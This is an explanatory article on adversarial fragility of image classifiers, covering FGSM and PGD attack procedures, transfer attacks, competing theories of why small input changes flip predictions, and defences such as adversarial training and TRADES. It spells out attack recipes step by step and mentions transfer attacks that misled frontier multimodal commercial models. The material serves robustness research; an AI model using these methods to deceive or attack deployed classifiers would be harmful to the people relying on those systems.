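# Adversarial Fragility of Neural Networks and the Geometry of Weight Space

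## What is adversarial fragility, and what is a network's weight space?

A neural network that classifies images accurately can still misclassify an image after someone makes a slight change designed to cause an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Raghavan and Thomson (2022), in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, call this weakness adversarial fragility. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, a network with ordinary training correctly labels 94.78% of the test photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The top-ranked network, trained to resist such attacks, reaches 73.71% under the same conditions.

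A network's output depends on its input, which an attacker can change, and on the weights it learned in training. Several proposed defences act on the weights, in the hope that a network whose behaviour is stable under small changes to its weights will also be stable under small changes to its input.

### The classifier as a function

A classifier is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the network's weights, both lists of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The weights are the adjustable strengths of the connections between the network's units. Even a small image classifier trained by Raghavan and Thomson has 1.4 million of them. The output is a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

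A loss L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training computes how the average loss over the training images changes with each weight, moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

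The same calculation, with the weights fixed and the image varying, gives the input gradient ∇ₓL. It has one entry for each of the 3,072 input values, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Most attacks depend on the input gradient, which ordinary training doesn't use.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. A small change can move an input near the boundary to the wrong side. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a drawing of two groups of points. A straight line separates the groups perfectly but cuts through the small squares drawn around the points. The inputs in any part of a square on the wrong side of the line are adversarial examples.

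### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius. The value of ε is only meaningful together with a measure of size, usually the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

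The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits permit quite different attacks. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 each, which gives a total ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a much smaller total change, but the attacker may apply all of it to one colour value, changing that value by half its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the four settings that the RobustBench leaderboards use: ℓ∞ with 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes; ℓ2 with 0.5 on CIFAR-10; and ℓ∞ with 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

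These radii are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers chose them so that no change within the limit should alter an image's true label. They add that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because a real-world attacker may also recolour or distort an image.

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under attack at a given radius. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the inputs for which no permitted change causes an error, but computing that exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because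 a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. To reduce this risk, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that withstood the earlier ones.

### A linear example

The simplest case in which small changes add up is a linear classifier with two classes. Its score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

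and it predicts one class when s is positive and the other when s is negative. Suppose s is positive and the attacker wants to lower it, with every input value free to move by at most ε. The best choice is to lower xᵢ by ε wherever wᵢ is positive and raise it by ε wherever wᵢ is negative. Each input value then contributes a drop of ε|wᵢ|, and the total drop is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 3,072 input values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the absolute weights sum to 30.72 and the score drops by about 0.96, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. If the score began at 0.5, it ends at about −0.46 and the prediction flips. Changing each value by a little over 4 of the 255 brightness steps would have been enough to flip it.

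Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size and each change is randomly positive or negative, the score typically moves by about 0.017, about 55 times less than under the deliberate attack. A classifier can also fail the standard test in one norm and pass it in another on the same image. Measured in ℓ2, the input with score 0.5 lies 0.90 from the decision boundary, beyond the standard radius of 0.5.

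*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument and tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, using handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. Adversarial changes within a radius of ε = 0.25, which leave the nearly black-and-white digits readable, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The paper also proposed that deep networks are fragile because they, too, behave almost linearly around each input. This proposal is less secure, because measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) show that a network's output bends considerably more along the direction of such an attack than along random directions. The linear sum shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it only approximates the behavior of a deep network.

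### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, carries the linear recipe over to any network with an input gradient. Near x, the loss changes by approximately the sum of each δᵢ times the matching entry of ∇ₓL. To make that sum as large as possible when no δᵢ may exceed ε, move every input value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM takes one gradient calculation and one step. For a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the worst possible change exactly. For a deep network, it uses the slope of the loss at x to approximate the loss out to the radius, which is often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 against a neural network for MNIST digits, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a step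 no larger than the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the slope after each one. With an ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
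3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection. Also return values below 0 or above 1 to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

A stronger version runs the whole procedure from several random starts and keeps the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, taking seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test. Seven steps in one direction would cover 14/255, so the projection regularly has to bring the input back within the radius.

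PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss, so it might miss much higher maxima elsewhere within the radius. Mądry and colleagues looked for these by starting PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do significantly better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own method. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, and RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

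### White-box and transfer attacks

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute ∇ₓL, which requires the network's weights. An attack with full knowledge of the network is called a white-box attack, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recommends it as the worst case for evaluating a classifier. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the weights trains or downloads a different network, called the surrogate, computes adversarial examples on it, and uses them against the target. This works because networks trained for the same task tend to share some errors.

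Tests that Mądry and colleagues ran on one CIFAR-10 network show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They had hardened the network by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%.

| Where the attack was computed | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the target itself (white-box) | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| On a separately trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | – |
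| On a copy trained only on ordinary images | 85.6% | 86.0% | – |

*Accuracy of the target network at ε = 8/255.*

Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary copy hardly affect the hardened network. Testing only with these would put its robust accuracy at about 86%, but white-box PGD brings it below 46%. Transfer attacks still threaten the largest current systems in practice. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed altered images on openly available models and used them to mislead ten frontier commercial models that accept images and text, with an average success rate of 77.1%.

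### How researchers found the phenomenon

Biggio and Roli trace the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. They changed the words with the largest weights, much as in the linear example above. For some years afterwards, some researchers believed that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

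Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested that belief with gradients in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They changed an input by gradient descent on the classifier's score and projected it back whenever it moved more than a set distance from the original. This is essentially the later PGD. The method made a classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7. It also got malicious PDF files past detectors. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacks built with full knowledge of the target.

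The neural networks in that experiment seemed much more robust at first. Biggio and colleagues found that the score was almost flat across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When they added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often. The adversarial examples had been there all along, but the flat score had blocked one method of searching for them.

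Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to visualise what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible, and they could produce one for every image they tried. Their definition used the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, whereas most later work fixes a radius and tests whether any error exists within it.

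Two comparisons by Szegedy and colleagues ruled out easy explanations. In the first, a network classified about half of the MNIST digits correctly even when heavy random noise made them hard for a person to read. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, though the average change per pixel was about one sixteenth as large. In the second, they trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Adversarial examples for the first network caused only 5.9% errors on the second, but enlarging the changes by more than half raised the error rate to 43%. Random noise of the same enlarged size caused 2.7% errors, so adversarial examples are not just an accident of one training run. Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM and the linear explanation a year later.

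### Weight space and the loss surface

So far we have changed x and kept the weights fixed. We now change the weights instead, keeping the data fixed. Each complete setting of a network's n weights is a point with n coordinates, and the space of all such points is the network's weight space. Nearby points represent networks whose weights differ slightly.

The average loss on the training images can be plotted as a height above each point in weight space. These heights form a surface, and training moves the network downhill on it. With unmodified images, the height is the clean loss. Replacing every image with the worst version an attacker could produce within the radius gives the adversarial loss, which forms a second, higher surface over the same space. A point can be low on the first surface and very high on the second. The undefended network on RobustBench, with 94.78% accuracy on clean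 images and 0% under attack, is at such a point.

A low point of the loss surface is called a minimum. Small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little around a flat minimum, but steeply around a sharp one. Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, such as by the curvature of the surface or by the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of the minimum.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) sketch the history of research on flat minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1994 that flat minima correspond to simpler networks, which should do better on new data. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues found that training on small batches of examples tended to end in flatter minima with lower test error. Dinh and colleagues showed the same year that rewriting a network's weights can change a standard measure of sharpness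 without changing the network's behaviour. Several training methods now seek out flat regions, but researchers still disagree about how well flatness predicts accuracy on new data. That debate concerns ordinary test images, and whether flatness also protects against deliberately chosen changes to an image is a separate question.

### Changing the input and changing the weights

Walter and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a flat loss might protect a network against changes to its input. The model only multiplies weights by inputs, so a change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. They argue that if the loss is flat around the weights, this change to the weights does little harm, and so neither does the change to the input.

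In the earlier example, the attack lowered the score by 0.96. If every value in the image is 0.5, subtracting about 0.00063 from each of the 3,072 weights lowers the score by the same amount. This change is about 6% of a typical weight, so it could well fall inside a flat region.

But the match holds only for that image. For a darker image whose values are all 0.1, the same change of weights lowers the score by 0.19, while the attacker can still lower it by 0.96. A change of weights that lowers every score makes errors more likely on images of the positive class and less likely on images of the negative class. Averaged over the training set, these effects can nearly cancel, so the surface looks flat. An attacker instead lowers the scores of positive images and raises those of negative images, which moves every image towards the wrong class.

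Depth adds a further difficulty because a change to the input can be exchanged exactly for a change to the weights only in the first layer, where the weights multiply the raw image. Nonlinear units reshape a perturbation before it reaches later layers, so a small change to the image may become a large change in the signals those layers receive. Walter and colleagues identify this nonlinearity as the main obstacle to extending the linear argument to real networks. A remedy that works through weight space must overcome this obstacle. It must also turn a property of the average loss, under one weight change shared by all images, into protection for each image against a perturbation made for that image alone.

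## Why can small input changes flip a trained classifier?

Researchers have proposed several causes of adversarial fragility. These are partly compatible, but each would require a different change to the weights to make a network robust.

### Many small effects in high dimensions

In a linear classifier, tiny changes to many input values add up, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. Some theorists have shown that, for certain data distributions, every decision boundary in a high-dimensional space lies close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier could be robust for such data.

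Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, find both arguments incomplete. Researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, so high dimension alone does not make fragility inevitable there. Some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers are no more robust. The linear argument also does not explain why training produces weights that let small input changes add up to a large change in the output.

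For a linear classifier, an image withstands every permitted attack if its score is larger than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example, the score was 0.5 and the attacker could remove 0.96. Halving every weight and the constant b would halve both numbers and leave the image just as vulnerable. To protect the image, new weights would have to produce the same score with an absolute sum about half as large. In a deep network, the input gradient replaces the weights and has to stay small throughout the permitted radius, not only at the image itself.

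### Predictive features that are easy to alter

Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks learn real patterns in the data that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input, such as how furry an animal looks, with an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack. Ordinary training uses any useful feature to lower the loss, including features that people cannot see.

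To test this idea, the researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to push each training image towards a randomly chosen class, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They then labelled each altered image as that class. To a person, the altered images look mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

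A stricter version of the experiment pushed every class towards the next one in a fixed order, so every altered dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned the visible content would call real dogs frogs and get every test image wrong. The network trained on these images got 43.7% right. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with the original procedure and 64.4% with the stricter one. The perturbations must therefore contain information that helps to classify ordinary images.

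The same researchers also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and an original image x, then altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the resulting image x's label, and it should have carried only the features that the robust network used. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

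| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

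*Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, with radii in ℓ2.*

Changing only the images gave ordinary training a good deal of robustness, though far less than adversarial training achieved.

Two published replies tested the relabelling result. Gabriel Goh, in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), found that the attack on random target classes also shifts some robust features slightly towards the new label, which explains a small part of the accuracy. Leakage doesn't explain the 43.7% result well, because the robust features in that version mostly point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make a network fragile, not that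 they are the only cause.

### Separating features from bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the weakness comes from features of the data and how much from blind spots of one particular set of weights. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the copies' outputs, they take the attack to have used a feature of the data. If those outputs hardly change, they call the image an adversarial bug. Their score is near 0 for a bug and about 1 when the copies' outputs change as much as they do between real images of the two classes.

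When the earlier experiments were repeated, training on relabelled images gave 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed order. With Nakkiran's non-transferring images, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, compared with 3.9% of the non-transferring ones.

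Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks at a radius of 3/255 scored below 0.10, which made them close to bugs. At the standard radius of 8/255, only 0.2% scored that low, so fixing the bugs alone would do little against PGD at that radius. Fixing only the features would not be enough either, because an attacker can search for bugs deliberately. At 16/255, examples built not to transfer still fooled their target 98.1% of the time.

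The experiment also included sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains for weights that keep the clean loss low even when they change slightly. At 3/255, SAM cut the share of near-bugs among successful attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest ℓ∞ change that altered the shared features averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without SAM, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051 (about 13/255). Smoothing the loss seems to remove blind spots but leave the network dependent on the same fragile features.

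Crawford and colleagues also trained a network on images rebuilt with a robust network. The new network kept 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 used shared features. The new network had therefore learned non-robust features from images meant to contain none, so a dataset alone does not determine which features a network learns.

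However, transfer between copies is imperfect evidence of a feature. The copies share an architecture and training method as well as data, so a weakness caused by the training method would transfer too.

If the feature account is right, a change of weights must replace the network's reliance on useful but fragile patterns with reliance on robust ones to make the network robust. Accuracy on ordinary images has to fall where no robust pattern carries the same information. A method that barely changes the outputs on ordinary images can therefore succeed only if robust patterns can reproduce those outputs.

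### Features that share dimensions

The feature account does not describe how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Raising the second and third by one unit each then lowers the reading of the first by one unit, even though the first feature itself has not changed. An attacker can therefore change the reading of one feature by changing many unrelated ones, which would explain why perturbations often look like noise.

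Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small artificial networks and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), they conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. According to that paper, correlations in the data determine which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data share weaknesses.

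Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to non-robust features. Elimadi trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Thirty features had a large amplitude, to represent robust features, and 70 had a small one, to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. The design makes this outcome likely, because the attack radius was several times the largest possible value of a small feature. The network also reconstructed inputs rather than classifying them.

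A fix would have to reduce the overlap between features, by storing fewer of them or by spreading them over more dimensions. Rotating all the feature directions together would not help, because it would change many weights but keep the angles between the directions, and therefore the overlaps, the same.

### Slopes away from the data

The training loss depends on the network's output only at the training images. Suppose a classifier with two inputs has the score

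s = x₁ − 0.5 + c(x₂ − 0.5),

and x₂ equals 0.5 in every training example. The last term is then zero throughout training, whatever the value of c. Gradient descent never changes c, because the gradient for c contains the same zero factor. If c happens to be 100, an attacker can cancel a score of 0.4 by changing x₂ by 0.004.

Natural images lie near a surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that training makes the network sensitive to changes perpendicular to this surface. In their account, the decision boundary first moves very close to the surface, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough to fit the labels if the network's output changes steeply perpendicular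 to the surface, so training tends to create this steep slope. An attacker can then change the classification by moving an image a short distance off the surface and across the boundary.

Both stages were directly visible in artificial data with two or three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. The image surface was approximated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Attacks confined to this surface needed much larger changes than unrestricted attacks, while those confined to the perpendicular directions needed changes at most 3% larger.

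This is weaker support than it seems, because the surface has so few dimensions that almost any change, even a random one, is nearly perpendicular to it. The second and third columns below give the length of a change divided by the length of its part along the surface, so a higher number means a more perpendicular change.

| Dataset | Adversarial change | Random change (expected) | Length of attack confined to the surface, relative to unrestricted attack |
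|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7.00 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.50 | 6.48 | 5.7 |

The adversarial changes are more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The longer attacks in the last column are also expected, because if a network is roughly linear near an image, restricting an attack to the same number of randomly chosen directions would lengthen it by about the factor in the third column. These measurements are consistent with the claim that training fails to remove slopes away from the data, but they give little support to the stronger claim that training creates especially steep ones.

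In Shamir and colleagues' interpretation of the relabelling experiment, the attack moves all cat images off the surface in one direction and all images of the other class in the opposite direction. A new network trained on these displaced images with their new labels ends up with nearly the same boundary as the original network, so it classifies ordinary cats correctly. The researchers consider this interpretation compatible with non-robust features, which would correspond to directions off the surface. They leave open why attacks transfer. If the slopes were only remnants of random starting weights, like c in the example, separately trained networks should not share them.

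In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that adversarial images occupy unusual positions. They blended pairs of ImageNet images that a network placed in the same class and recorded the highest loss along each blend. This peak loss averaged 2.27 for two real images and 5.82 for a real and an adversarial one, over 5,000 pairs of each kind. The comparison is indirect because the adversarial image still looks like a member of another class, so the blend passes between two different kinds of picture.

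If this account is right, changing the weights could remove the weakness without reducing clean accuracy. In the example, setting c to zero leaves every training output unchanged. But the clean loss is the same at c = 0 and c = 100, so finding this change requires another signal, such as inputs off the surface or a penalty on the slope. Shamir and colleagues also expect a tradeoff in real networks, since gentler slopes require deeper dimples and sharper bends in the boundary.

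### The bias of gradient training

Even when robust weights exist, gradient training may not find them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where each term is one unit and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Their theorem builds on an earlier result about training with the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly with a low enough loss, further training moves the direction of its weight vector towards a solution of the conditions for a particular problem: find the smallest weights for which yᵢN(xᵢ) is at least 1 on every training example. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every optimum of the problem meets but which other points can meet too.

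Small weights do not guarantee robustness, as a simple case from the paper shows. Take d training inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate equal to √d, and give half of them each label. Two networks, each with one unit per input, both produce exactly +1 or −1 on the training data:

- In the robust network, the weights of unit j are 2xⱼ/d and its bias bⱼ is −1. Each input activates only its own unit, and flipping the output takes a change of at least √d/2 in ℓ2.
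- In the fragile network, the weights are xⱼ/d and the biases are zero. Each input sits exactly at the threshold of all the other units. A change of length 2√2 can activate every unit of the opposite class a little, and together they flip the output.

With d = 3,072, no input change shorter than 27.7 flips the robust network's output, while a change of length 2.83 is enough to flip the fragile network's. Yet the fragile network's squared weights and biases add up to only about half the robust network's total.

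The general theorem makes the following assumptions:

- All m training inputs have length √d.
- Each class makes up at least a fixed fraction of the data.
- The inputs are nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).
- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and reaches a low enough loss.

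For every network that meets the KKT conditions, an attacker can then flip the classification of every training example by adding or subtracting a single vector z, proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ. The length of z is at most of order √(d/m), while there exists a network that withstands changes of order √d. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights.

The limit on the number of training examples, m, is strict. In 3,072 dimensions, it allows only 1,024 examples even when the inputs are all perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments in up to 1,000 dimensions with d^1.5 examples, well past the limit, where d is the number of dimensions. One small perturbation still flipped the classification of every example on the margin (those with the lowest scores), which made up at least 92% of the data. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

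The theorem concerns training examples only. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new test points. Their data form k round clusters with spread σ, whose centres μ have length √d, and every point in a cluster has the same label. The number of training examples must be at least k(ln d)², so that every cluster appears in the data, but may not grow too fast with d. The spread is at most 1, and the clusters must satisfy

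k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres. For large d, the trained network classifies new points accurately, but one perturbation of order √(d/k) flips almost all of them. A robust network on the same data would withstand changes of √d/8. It reacts near each point to the direction of one cluster, whereas the trained network reacts to the directions of all k.

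Ordinary image data is far from meeting these conditions. With 3,072 dimensions and perfectly perpendicular centres, the inequality allows at most nine clusters when σ is 1/√d, about 0.018, and none when σ is 1. Raw photographs are also not close to perpendicular to one another, because their pixel values are never negative. Neither theorem covers deep networks. The theorems prove that gradient training can cause fragility by itself, but not that it does so in a typical image classifier.

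The theorems also show how the explanations can be true together. In the cluster setting, the universal perturbation points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. An input's inner product with this sum classifies new points correctly, so it is a useful but non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The data also contain robust features, but gradient training produces a network that is sensitive to the non-robust one. Every network trained this way has the same weakness, so attacks transfer between these networks.

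Where these theorems apply, a change of weights can make the network robust only by moving it away from all the solutions that gradient flow approaches, because these KKT solutions are all fragile. Multiplying all the weights and biases by suitable constants does not change the predictions, and adding hidden units does not help. Even a robust network would become fragile if ordinary training continued for long enough, because the theorems hold from any starting point once the training loss is low enough.

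## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training is the most successful defence, and nearly every high score on RobustBench comes from some form of it. It minimises the adversarial loss rather than the clean loss, which can be equally low for robust and fragile weights. It reduces clean accuracy, takes a great deal of computation, and protects mainly against the kind of input change used in training. Other defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but usually at a smaller radius or with lower accuracy.

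### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one problem inside another:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

The attacker's task is the inner maximum, finding the permitted change to an image that most increases the current network's loss. The trainer then looks for weights that keep the loss low on those altered images, which is the outer minimum. If the maximum loss for an image were close to zero, no permitted attack on that image could succeed. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the maximum and gradient descent approximates the minimum.

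On CIFAR-10, one training step ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with seven-step PGD at a radius of 8/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute how the loss on them changes with each weight.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images. The next time an original comes up, attack it afresh with the new weights.

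Step 3 doesn't account for how changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that this doesn't matter if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Suppose an attacker had only two perturbations, with losses of 3 and 2. After a small enough change of weights, the first would still be worse, so the maximum loss would change at the same rate as the first perturbation's loss. A real network trained with PGD meets neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

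A linear classifier shows what this does to the weights, because its inner maximum has an exact solution. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the worst attack lowers y·s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the adversarial logistic loss is

ln(1 + exp(−y·s + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))).

For the image with a score of 0.5 in the earlier example, the clean loss is 0.47 and the adversarial loss is 0.95. Adversarial training penalises every weight by ε per unit of its size. If the two classes are equally common and all images count equally, training at ε = 8/255 shrinks the weights on non-robust features, which here are input values whose average differs between the classes by less than 16/255.

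The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM examples at 8/255, the networks fitted that narrow set of perturbations, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the classes. Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify ordinary images.

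### TRADES

A robust classifier can fail by getting the original image wrong, or by getting the original right and the altered one wrong. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines the boundary error as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The robust error equals the clean error plus the boundary error. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so its clean error is 6.3% and its boundary error is about 20%.

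Their training method, TRADES, gives each error its own term:

L(x, y; w) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the original and altered images the same answer, whether or not it is correct. β sets the balance between the two terms.

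Zhang and colleagues show with an artificial example that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has clean and robust errors of 50% each. No training method could avoid this conflict, because the classes lie closer together than the perturbation radius. The example doesn't establish that this is also true of photographs of cats and lorries at a radius of 8/255.

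On RobustBench, the TRADES network has about nine points more robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture (53.08% against 44.04%) and about two points less clean accuracy (84.92% against 87.14%). A larger β does not always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), raising β from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. TRADES also needs careful testing because, as the review in *Auto-ART* (2026) notes, some settings make the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

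### Extra and synthetic images

Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the best network trained only on the dataset's 50,000 training images reaches 58.09% robust accuracy. All 37 networks above it used additional photographs or synthetic images.

Extra photographs do not need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a method in which an ordinary network first labels them, and a second network then learns to reproduce those labels on both the original photographs and their attacked versions.

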